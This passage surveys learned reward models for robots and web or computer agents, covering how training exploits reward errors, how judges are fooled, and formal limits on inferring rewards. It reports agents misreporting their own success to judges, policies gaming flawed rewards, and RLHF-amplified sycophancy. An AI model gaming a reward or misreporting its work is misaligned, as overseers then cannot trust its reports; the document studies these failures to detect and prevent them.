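Robometer compares reasonably well with other reward models. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* tested 27 ways of scoring robots on real recordings, including 34 failures in which the robot's movements looked right but had no effect or broke a condition in the instruction. Robometer scored 9% of these failures as high as a typical success at the same task, compared with 56% for TOPReward and 6% for the general-purpose model GPT-6.1 Sol. The drawer task is harder in one respect, because the right and wrong objects look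 alike and differ mainly in position. How often Robometer rewards the wrong object in practice will depend a lot on how many similar objects are in view.

### Which outcomes become more common

It may seem odd that training increased wrong-object failures at all, since Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score. The explanation comes from a simplified model of training, in which the policy earns reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Let π₀(τ) be the probability of execution τ under the initial policy, π(τ) its probability after training, and r(τ) its reward. Training maximises

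Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))

The *KL divergence* is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the price of diverging, so a large β means weak optimisation. To find the best policy, one attaches a multiplier λ to the condition that the probabilities add up to 1 and sets the derivative with respect to π(τ) to zero:

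r(τ) − β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) − β + λ = 0

Solving for π(τ) gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is close to the maximum-entropy formula that LC-RL uses to infer a reward from demonstrations, except that here the reward is known and the initial policy supplies the starting probabilities. Korbak, Perez and Buckley describe the formula, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), as a form of Bayesian updating, with the initial policy as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

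*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that no other policy does equally well. Written in terms of π*, the policy in the formula, the objective is β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

The same reweighting applies to whole classes of outcome. If p₀(c) is the initial share of class c, its new share is

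p(c) = p₀(c) · (average of exp(r/β) within c) / (average of exp(r/β) over all executions)

When β is large, exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · (1 + (mean reward of c − overall mean reward)/β)

Under weak optimisation, an outcome therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, even if it scores no higher than success.

The drawer figures show how this works. The average Robometer score over all of the initial policy's executions was 0.32, which means that the other failures averaged about 0.18. As a simplification, suppose every execution in a class gets exactly the class's average score, and set 1/β to 1:

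| Outcome | Initial share | Average score | exp(score) | New share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | about 23% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | about 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | about 58% |

For example, the new share of wrong-object failures is 0.141 × 1.84 divided by the average weight, 1.41. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow by roughly a third because both score far higher than the many executions in which the robot achieved little.

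As 1/β increases further in this calculation, the wrong-object share rises to about 37% and then falls. At the peak, only about 4% of executions are other failures, so successes and wrong-object failures have little left to replace. The 0.03 advantage of successes starts to reduce the wrong-object share only at that point.

Luo and colleagues' own calculation is less crude. It reweights each of the 512 initial executions by its own score and chooses β so that the average reward rises as much as it did in training. This predicts increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. One wouldn't expect an exact match, because PPO limits each update instead of penalizing the total distance from the initial policy. Training can also create behaviour that the initial policy never produced, whereas reweighting only changes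 how often existing behaviour occurs. The rule is more reliable for predicting which outcomes will become more common than for predicting the size of the increase.

The same condition explains why language models can learn to agree with a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia showed that light training on a learned reward makes this more common when answers that agree with the belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. Luo and colleagues' contribution was to test the condition on robots and use it to make predictions before training.

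### Stronger optimisation

As optimisation gets stronger, the highest-scoring executions matter more than the averages. If most of those are wrong-object failures, they eventually replace successes too.

The team observed this in a more restricted experiment. As in the RoboReward experiments, the robot's policy turns random noise into movements, but here training could only select from 24 fixed noise sequences. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Anyone monitoring success would have noticed the problem. The mistake is easiest to miss under milder optimisation, when low-scoring failures can still turn into successes.

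The rule also predicted the change in wrong-object failures better than AUROC did. Across the drawer runs that used Robometer, this change had a correlation of 0.80 with the rule's prediction and 0.10 with the initial AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures.

A robot can exploit errors in a score even if its policy never changes. In *best-of-N* selection, the policy proposes several actions, a scoring program rates them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this by deliberately adding errors to the scoring program. With random errors of about 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects, a robot that had to hand over a soda completed the task in 50% of episodes when choosing among 5 actions, but in only 10% when choosing among 75. Having more candidates makes it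 more likely that one of them scores highly by mistake.

The soda task is an extreme case, and it was run for only ten episodes at each setting. Averaged over 60 tasks and three kinds of error, choosing among 75 actions instead of taking the first one still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate scoring program, safe completion rose to 49.8%.

It sometimes helped to choose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scores, as in the formula above, so that a single overestimated action had less influence. This raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% when the scoring program overestimated how strongly the arm would respond to commands, but it helped less with the random position errors.

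### Predictions for stacking cubes

A successful prediction is more convincing than an explanation found after the fact, so Luo and colleagues tested the rule on another task before training any policies on that task. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or a similar red. An execution counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot stacked the decoy.

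The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it chose between the cubes mostly by position. Swapping the near-red decoy and the target hardly changed how often it took the cube from the first position, which was 74% and 78% of its stacks in one scene and 17% and 23% in another. Stacking the decoy therefore mainly replaces stacking the target, so the decoy's average score should be compared with the target's, not with the average over all executions.

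Robometer's average scores also depended more on position than on which of the two red cubes the robot had stacked:

| Cube stacked | From the first position | From the second position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright red target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The team used these scores to make three predictions:

- **Target in the first position, near-red decoy in the second.** Stacking the decoy scores 0.67 and stacking the target 0.55, so wrong-object failures should grow. They rose from 20% to 69%.
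- **Target in the second position, near-red decoy in the first.** Stacking the target scores 0.73 and stacking the decoy 0.52, so they should not grow. They fell from 18% to zero.
- **Target in the first position, with training on both decoys.** Robometer scores stacks of the blue decoy below 0.2, which brings the decoys' average down to about 0.45, against 0.67 for the target. Wrong-object failures should not grow, and they again fell from 18% to zero.

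In the two placements where the rule predicted no growth, success rose to 88% and 84%. The same reward model can therefore train the right behaviour or the wrong one, depending on where each cube is placed.

The result with both decoys is the most surprising, because near-red decoys still scored highly in the second position. If the rule applied to each decoy separately, the robot would have stacked the near-red one more often. It didn't, because the policy chooses one position for both decoys, and the low scores for blue made the second position a bad choice overall.

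*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a related effect in language models. Its experiments used a faulty checking program that accepted one wrong answer to each of 64 questions. They varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer while keeping the program's error rate constant. Models exploited the errors more when more questions shared an answer, but this effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model. How much a policy exploits an error therefore depends on what it learns from other cases as well as on how often the error occurs.

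Anyone applying the rule to a robot must therefore know which outcomes compete. If the team had compared the decoy's score with the average over all executions, as in the drawer task, the rule would have predicted growth in all three placements, incorrectly for two of them.

### Checking a reward before training

The rule requires only executions of the initial policy, so it can be applied before training. A researcher can run the initial policy, label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score them all with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the executions they compete with, training will probably make those failures more common.

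The check was right in all nine studies in which the team trained the full policy. In five, it predicted that wrong-object failures would grow, and the learned reward led to more of them than the ground-truth reward did. In the other four, it predicted no growth, and failures grew no more than they did under the ground-truth reward. The team made seven of these predictions before training. The other two were for the drawer experiments with Robometer's success estimate, one from each initial policy.

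RoboReward 8B gave wrong-object failures and successes the same average score, 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, so comparing the two would have given no clear warning. But the average over all executions was lower, at 0.79, and the check correctly predicted growth.

The check takes 120 to 512 executions, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The labels can be automatic in a simulator. On a physical robot, a person can label the executions by watching the videos, which is manageable for a single round of tests. The team applied the check to the 120 hardware trials of the initial policy, and Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with an overall average of 0.10.

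The nine studies cover only two simulated tasks, and the team tested only the drawer task on a physical robot. In both tasks, the wrong object was obvious in advance. The check can't warn about a kind of failure that nobody thought to label or that the initial policy never produces.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check predicts a problem, training more gently isn't enough. In the drawer experiment with the second initial policy, wrong-object failures had already increased a quarter of the way through training and rose at every later measurement. Using the difference between each video's scores under "open the middle drawer" and "open the top drawer" as the reward made things worse, because Robometer gives the middle drawer an even higher score when the instruction names the top one.

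Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer receives. After each practice episode, they used the simulator's record of the scene at each of the eight frames to return every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position. They left the robot and the named object where they were, then rendered the frames again. Robometer scored the new images with the original instruction. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its starting position, so the robot seemed to have achieved very little.

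This *re-rendered reward* reduced the average score of wrong-object failures on the drawer task from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes kept almost the same score. The check predicted that wrong-object failures would not grow, and in training they changed by 1.9 points while success rose by 14.1, almost exactly as with the ground-truth reward. On the physical robot, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on the original Robometer score. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-object failures had risen to 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

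Rendering the images a second time might by itself have changed the scores, so the team ran a control that rendered the scene again without moving anything back. The robot still stacked the decoy in 47 to 91 of 128 test episodes, and wrong-object failures on the drawer task rose from 72 to 133 out of 512. The improvement therefore came from moving the objects back.

A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, failed on the drawer task. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot also moved another drawer by at least that much. Training on this rule reduced successes to 25.

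Re-rendering hides everything that happens to the other objects from the reward model. If the robot knocked a cup off the cabinet, the images that Robometer scored would still show the cup in its place, so the damage would not lower the robot's reward. The method is also better suited to tasks in which the robot can leave other objects alone. If a robot has to lift a book to reach the box underneath, re-rendering the book in its original place would produce an impossible scene.

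The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator during training, because nobody can put a real drawer back this way in a recorded video. A robot that trains in the real world needs a different correction, such as a classifier trained on labelled outcomes. The team trained one on 384 labelled executions of the drawer task and used its estimated probability of success as the reward. Success rose by 15.8 points, and wrong-object failures did not increase. The simulator supplied those labels, but a person would have to supply them for a physical robot.

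## Reward models for agents that carry out people's requests

The drawer robot had only one instruction, and Luo and colleagues knew in advance which mistake to look for. An assistant that shops online or edits spreadsheets gets a different request every time, so its reward model has to score tasks it was not prepared for.

In the same year as AGILE, one of its co-authors, Jan Leike, helped to propose learned rewards for such open-ended work. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that behave as their users intend. They proposed that the user give feedback on the agent's behaviour, that a reward model learn from this feedback, and that the agent train on the model's scores while more feedback comes in. As in AGILE, the reward model learns what the agent should achieve, and the policy learns how to achieve it.

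The proposal assumes that a model can learn intentions accurately enough from data. It also assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, users can train agents to do things they couldn't demonstrate themselves. Leike and colleagues give yes-or-no questions as an exception, because checking a bare "yes" can be as hard as answering the question.

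Some outcomes are hard for anyone to evaluate. To judge a novel written by an agent, the user would have to read all of it. The paper suggests training other agents to help, for example by summarising the plot or checking the grammar. These tasks are narrower, so users can train the helpers with reward models too, and then use their help to train the agent that writes the novel. Whether the helpers' mistakes would accumulate was an open question.

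Leike and colleagues expected five problems. The feedback might cost too much, and the reward model might fail in situations unlike those it learned from. The agent might find loopholes in the reward. Some outcomes, such as sending a disastrous email, are too harmful to allow even once during training. Finally, an agent might fail to learn good behaviour even from a correct reward.

The proposal describes loopholes in the reward model as possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. In an earlier experiment with Atari games, researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent on it. The reward from the model rose while the agent's game score plummeted. The proposal therefore continues collecting feedback during training.

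### Marking progress in a simulated room

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this approach to open-ended requests in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D room full of household objects. For five minutes, one person asked questions or made requests, such as "Take the tissue roll and put it in the bath tub", and an agent or another person carried them out. Annotators then watched the recordings and marked moments of progress, such as picking up the roll, and moments of regress, such as dropping it. They made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes.

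Annotators often choose the better of two attempts, but two free-form episodes can involve different rooms, requests and conversations. The team therefore compared moments within one episode, using a method called *Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry*. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability σ(U(A) − U(B)), where U is the *utility* of an option and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

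Here U₁ is the utility of the episode up to an earlier moment, and U₂ is its utility up to a later one. A neural network computes both from the images and dialogue so far. The Interactive Agents Team's training algorithm uses a different loss depending on the marks between the two moments:

| Marks between the two moments | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Only progress | −log σ(U₂ − U₁) |
| Only regress | −log σ(U₁ − U₂) |
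| None | C · (U₂ − U₁)² |

The constant C sets how strongly training pushes the model to keep the utility steady when nothing notable happens. Training skips pairs that have both kinds of mark between them. Suppose the agent picks up the tissue roll and an annotator marks this as progress. The loss is 0.13 if the utility rises from 1 to 3, and 2.13 if it falls from 3 to 1.

The reward at each step is the change in utility, U(t + 1) − U(t). An agent gains nothing overall by repeatedly picking up the roll and dropping it, provided the utility falls as far as it rose. The same is true of the robot rewards based on changes in progress. The team also created examples of failure by pairing episodes with the wrong request, much as Lee and colleagues later did for RoboReward.

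Reinforcement learning takes far more practice than people could supervise live. The team instead recreated the room from a recorded episode, replayed what the person had said and done, and let the agent act freely. The drawback is that a replayed person can't answer a clarifying question.

The agents first learned by behavioural cloning. On requests to put one object next to another, cloning stopped improving performance after about 700,000 updates, while adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. In live sessions, people judged the resulting agent successful 89% of the time, which was 93% of the human success rate. It also beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters.

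The team trained other agents on programmed rewards for six kinds of task. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 scenarios taken from sessions with people. This shows that the six programmed rewards cover little of what people ask for. It doesn't show that a programmed reward is worse for a task it does cover.

Repeating the feedback also helped. For requests to build a tower, the team collected 55,000 episodes, trained an agent, collected 66,000 more episodes with the new agent, and trained again. The second agent scored higher than people on this task. However, the annotations were expensive, and the team noted that this kind of reward model is useful only for behaviour close to the current policy's.

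### How a judge scores a web task

Agents that operate websites and computers now start from pretrained models, and a pretrained model often replaces the annotators too. This model, called a *judge*, receives the request and a record of the run, including the agent's actions and screenshots, and outputs a verdict. Leike and colleagues wanted agents to help users evaluate, whereas these judges usually replace the user's evaluation.

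Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a judge called the Universal Verifier. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the organic ones are unavailable. The judge works as follows:

1. A language model writes a list of criteria, each worth some points, from the request alone. If it also received the agent's record, it would tend to write criteria that suited what the agent had done. Buying organic berries and buying ordinary ones become conditional criteria.
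2. The model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and keeps the most relevant few per criterion.
3. It extracts evidence from these screenshots, such as a "sold out" label on the organic berries, and drops the criteria whose conditions don't hold.
4. It scores the remaining criteria. Where the screenshots contradict the agent's own account, the screenshots take precedence.
5. It checks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in the basket.
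6. It gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The *process score* is the points earned divided by the points available on the applicable criteria, and the *outcome* is the final verdict of success or failure. Suppose finding the berries is worth 4 points and buying them 6. An agent that buys ordinary berries because the organic ones are sold out scores 10/10 and succeeds. If the shop requires a password the agent doesn't have, the agent can still get full process credit, but the outcome is a failure because the user has no berries. Training on the outcome alone would penalise the agent for lacking the password, but using only the process score would reward it despite the failure.

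The Universal Verifier wrongly accepted 1–8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% for an earlier judge called WebJudge and at least 45% for the WebVoyager project's judge. Rosset and colleagues attribute the difference to the Universal Verifier's combined design choices. The three systems also use different language models, and the Universal Verifier uses the newest, GPT-5.2.

### What judges get wrong

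The standard early test of these judges was *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models. The tasks come from five existing benchmarks and range from online shopping to IT administration. Six experts labelled whether each run succeeded, had side effects, or got stuck in a loop. On a sample that two people labelled, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

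None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs they accepted were failures:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programmed checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, with the final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

Many of the judges' errors came from accepting the agent's own account. One agent was asked to open the item in the second row and second column of a page, but it opened one from the first row and wrote that it was the right one. A judge without the screenshots agreed. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim.

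In other cases the record was accurate but the judge overlooked part of the request. One agent was told to buy cereal but only put it in the basket, and the judge described it as purchased. Another declared the task impossible instead of reporting the travel time it had found, and the judge still accepted the run. Judges were even worse at detecting side effects. When GPT-4o mini reported one, it was right only about 7% of the time.

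Newer judges make different mistakes. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 of these runs without showing them screenshots. The general-purpose language models had a precision of 77–89% but a recall of only 35–65%, so they rejected many successful runs.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 new runs on websites, phones and desktop computers and tested 27 judges. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, but its accuracy fell to 69.7% on a harder subset, where rejecting every run would have scored about 70%. Across all judges, wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones three to one.

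Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the judges' verdicts and lowered their accuracy by 7.2 points, while changing which screenshots they received moved accuracy by less than half a point. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative, which makes them easy to mislead. But removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points, so the record of actions made up much of the useful text, and it is harder for an agent to misreport its actions than its progress.

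The wrong-object problem from robotics also appears on computers. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with pairs of similar instructions. People wrote the pairs, recorded themselves carrying out each instruction, and then swapped the instructions to create failures. In one of the 1,373 resulting examples, the request is for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it correctly. When one model judged the runs without their instructions, it called 98.9% of both the correct and the swapped ones successful.

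The recordings are long, with a median of 121 steps. Some judges received the whole record in one prompt, while others worked as agents that could open individual screenshots. The table gives results on the harder part of the benchmark:

| Judge | Correct runs accepted | Swapped runs rejected | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, as an agent | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, single prompt | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
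| Qwen 3.6 27B, single prompt | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, as an agent | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |

The best two averages are only about three points apart, but Qwen wrongly accepted 38.5% of the swapped runs and GPT-5.5 only 10%. For training an agent, that difference probably matters more than the averages, because the agent learns to exploit false positives. Side effects were again the hardest failures to identify. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run that posted a message to the wrong Slack channel, which reached all staff.

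### Training on a judge's verdicts

Live websites often have no programmed check to train on. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent on live websites with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The agent received a positive reward only if the judge accepted the run and the agent's commands were correctly formatted. Before this training, the agent had learned to copy just 412 demonstrations. After training on about 2,200 tasks, it completed 67.0% of the tasks in a live web benchmark, more than earlier open agents.

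A typical training run required 43,200 verdicts and cost about $545, or 1.3 cents per verdict. Sun and colleagues paid about ten cents per verdict for Claude Opus 4.8, their most accurate judge. At that price, the same run would cost roughly $4,200. Both teams therefore trained smaller, cheaper judges.

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three judges with programmed checks as the training reward. They used OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that come with checks, and trained agents to operate a browser, a presentation program and the operating system. Their own judge, SeekJudge, turns an agent's run into a text timeline, then uses questions about one screenshot at a time to produce graded scores for the run and its steps. The other two, CUAJudge and OS-Themis, gave yes-or-no verdicts.

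The programmed checks also scored every practice run, whatever the reward, so the team could see when a judge's approval rose without a matching rise in success. These are the results for agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B, with changes in percentage points over 75 training steps:

| Training reward | Practice runs the reward accepts | Practice runs the checks accept | Success on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
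| Programmed checks | +16.0 | +16.0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | +13.7 | +9.5 | 31.6% |
| CUAJudge | +30.1 | +5.1 | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | +7.9 | +5.0 | 25.6% |

With CUAJudge, the checks did not confirm 25 of the 30.1 points gained. The judge's acceptance rate was 7.4 points below that of the checks before training but 17.7 points above it by the end, so measuring its leniency beforehand would have given no warning. Success rose despite the exploitation, as it did with the robot and the drawers.

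The programmed checks make mistakes, which could explain part of the gap. On another set of about 1,000 runs, they disagreed with a strong judge 71 times. A person who didn't know which verdict was which sided with the judge in 48 of those cases. Errors at that rate would not account for 25 points unless training made them much more common.

On new tasks, SeekJudge scored an average of 3.3 points higher than the programmed checks across two base models, even though those same checks measured success. This lead was nearly three times the standard error. The checks gave the best results on the training tasks, so agents trained with the checks may have learned more that was specific to those tasks. Each of the three areas had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks.

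SeekJudge's reward also depended partly on the checks. Wan and colleagues used them to label about 1,000 runs by the untrained agents, then used those labels to fit the conversion from the judge's ratings to a reward. When they instead used a conversion fitted on other data in one setting, success on new tasks fell from 38.8% to 36.5%, still well above the 30.4% for training on the checks.

A judge's error rate can also change because the agent gets better. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used fixed judges to assess successive versions of coding agents and found that the judges accepted a larger share of failed solutions from more capable agents. A plausible reason is that a more capable agent's failures look more like successes.

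Correcting for a judge's known errors can make a comparison between agents less accurate if the error rates were measured on an older agent. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures from an old agent that succeeds half the time, so it accepts 55% of all runs. The new agent also succeeds half the time, but the judge accepts 90% of its successes and 30% of its failures, or 60% of its runs, so the new agent appears 5 points better. Correcting this with the old error rates gives (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 57%, which makes the new agent appear 7 points better. In Li's coding experiments, reusing the old version's error rates raised the error in comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

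*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes several defences. ZeroGUI queries its judge several times and accepts a run only if all the answers agree. WebRL trains its reward model on runs by the current policy, as AGILE did. According to the survey, keeping judges reliable during prolonged training is still an open problem.

### What programmed checks miss, and what they catch

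A program that checks a computer task can inspect files and databases directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), such a program runs a list of tests after the agent finishes, and the reward is the share that pass. If three of four tests pass, the reward is 0.75.

A check works only for conditions that somebody wrote down. In one AgentRewardBench task, an agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered Acadia National Park in a full sentence, and the check rejected the answer because it didn't exactly match "Acadia National Park". Checks on live websites also go out of date, for instance when a company replaces the chief executive whose name is the expected answer.

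The effect on measured success can be large. These are the success rates of four agents on WebArena, one of the benchmarks in *AgentRewardBench*, according to each method:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Programmed checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

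Two methods with opposite biases can agree on a wrong ranking. The judge overestimated every agent and the checks underestimated them all, but both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher.

A judge has trouble with facts that the screen doesn't show clearly. In *AgentHorizon*, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a correct run because it concluded that a copy of some code was in the wrong folder. A program could have checked the folder's contents directly.

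Judges can be precise enough to select training data. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), annotators who didn't know the judge's scores reviewed 480 runs it had accepted. They found 475 full successes, five partial ones and no outright failures. The judge was this precise partly because it rejected unfinished work, since 406 of the 480 rejected runs in the sample were partial successes. But the agents weren't training against the judge's score when they produced these runs, so the results don't show how reliable the judge would be as a reward.

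Sometimes a judge and a check disagree because they apply different standards. In Li's tests with two customer-service agents, the programmed check put one agent nine points ahead, but one judge ranked the other agent higher because it penalised a habit in how the first handled requests. The check tests only the final state of the database, so whether the judge was wrong depends on whether the task's writers cared how the agent reached that state.

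## Formal limits on turning a specification into a reward

Better judges and more careful checks would remove many of the errors described so far. Other problems would remain even with unlimited data and computing power, because they follow from what a reward is and how training uses it. Proofs of these limits usually concern small, idealised worlds with finitely many states, and each depends on assumptions that a designer can sometimes avoid.

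### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Many rewards can fit the same demonstration, which Ng and Russell call *degeneracy* in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by the largest margin. This excludes the zero reward, because its margin is zero. Maximum-entropy methods also exclude it, because under a zero reward they predict that people will choose routes at random.

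Another ambiguity survives both remedies. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied bonuses based on a *potential*, a function Φ that gives each state a number:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows action a in state s. Over an execution that starts in s₀, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

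Every later potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. (If the execution ends, the potential of its final state must be zero.) All policies therefore lose the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change is safe in every environment, except multiplying the reward by a positive number. For example, a robot that earns 1 for every step towards the fruit bowl and loses nothing for stepping away can earn more by walking back and forth than by arriving. A bonus based on a potential prevents this, as does rewarding changes in progress.

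This technique, called *potential-based shaping*, can help an agent learn faster when the reward is already known. The bonus that helped the DQN agents in Fu's simulated houses relied on it. But the same result is a problem when inferring a reward, because r and r′ explain the demonstrations equally well.

### When the ambiguity matters

Both rewards would produce the same behaviour in the house where the demonstrations took place, but the difference between them can matter when someone re-optimises the learned reward elsewhere.

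Suppose an agent stands in a hallway, with a kitchen on the left and a bedroom on the right. It earns 1 for every step it spends in the kitchen, and the discount is 0.9. Staying in the kitchen is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The hallway is one step away, so it is worth 9, and the bedroom is worth 8.1. If we use these values as potentials and store the result as a reward for each action, the two moves from the hallway earn

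left: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0

right: 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71

Both this reward and the original one lead the agent to turn left. If the two rooms are swapped, the stored reward still penalises turning right, although the kitchen is now on the right. The agent avoids every penalty by turning left into the bedroom, coming back and turning left again, and it never reaches the kitchen.

The mistake was to attach the bonus to the action. If the bonus depended on the room the agent enters, then after the swap turning right would earn 0 and turning left would earn −1.71, so the agent would go to the kitchen.

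AIRL's state-only reward, from Fu, Luo and Levine, avoids the problem because a reward that depends only on the current state can include almost no potential-based bonus. The bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on s alone only if every state the agent can enter from s has the same potential. The agent can enter both the kitchen and the bedroom from the hallway, so their potentials must be equal. If links like this connect all the states, the potential is the same everywhere, and the bonus only adds a constant to the reward.

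Random outcomes create a worse ambiguity, because very different rewards can have the same average. Suppose a robot slides a cup, which lands on a tray half the time and on the floor otherwise. The true reward is 1 for the tray and 0 for the floor, an average of 0.5. A reward of −9 for the tray and 10 for the floor has the same average, so an ideal planner would value the slide equally under both. If a better grip makes the cup land on the tray 90% of the time, the average true reward rises to 0.9, while the average of the other reward falls to −7.1.

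We could give that last figure any value by choosing different numbers that average 0.5. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves this in general. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, we can pick any average value for each action, and some reward that fits all the training data will produce it. This holds even with unlimited demonstrations from an optimal or noisily optimal expert.

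The proof requires a reward that can depend on the next state, so it does not apply to a reward model that scores only the current image, such as AGILE's. Such a model may still fail to transfer, because its network may have learned to recognise the worktop under the fruit bowl.

Demonstrations from several environments can remove much of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that the behaviour of two noisily optimal agents with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant, if their environments differ in a suitable way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace this all-or-nothing condition with a measure of how different the environments are. They also show when a reward learned from one expert still works under small changes in the dynamics.

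The kind of data also affects how much we can learn about a reward. Suppose people compare pairs of executions and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with total reward as the utility. If they prefer A to B 73% of the time, A's total reward must be about 1 higher than B's. If they never make a mistake, we learn that A is better but not by how much. Noisy comparisons can therefore contain more information than perfect ones. The size of the difference matters when outcomes depend on chance, because knowing that good beats mediocre and mediocre beats bad doesn't tell us whether to accept a mediocre outcome or risk a bad one for a chance at a good one. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on people making mistakes exactly as the model assumes.

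### People who may not act on their preferences

All of these results assume that the demonstrator is at least roughly good at getting what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the policy p(R).

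A person who walks to the fruit bowl in every house may be a good planner who wants to reach it, a bad planner who wants to avoid it but always chooses the worst action for that aim, or someone who wants nothing and walks there out of habit. Every reward fits the behaviour under some planner, so watching the person in more houses can't show what they want.

Choosing the simplest explanation probably won't identify what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The habit explanation is already close to this minimum, because it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases will probably be longer.

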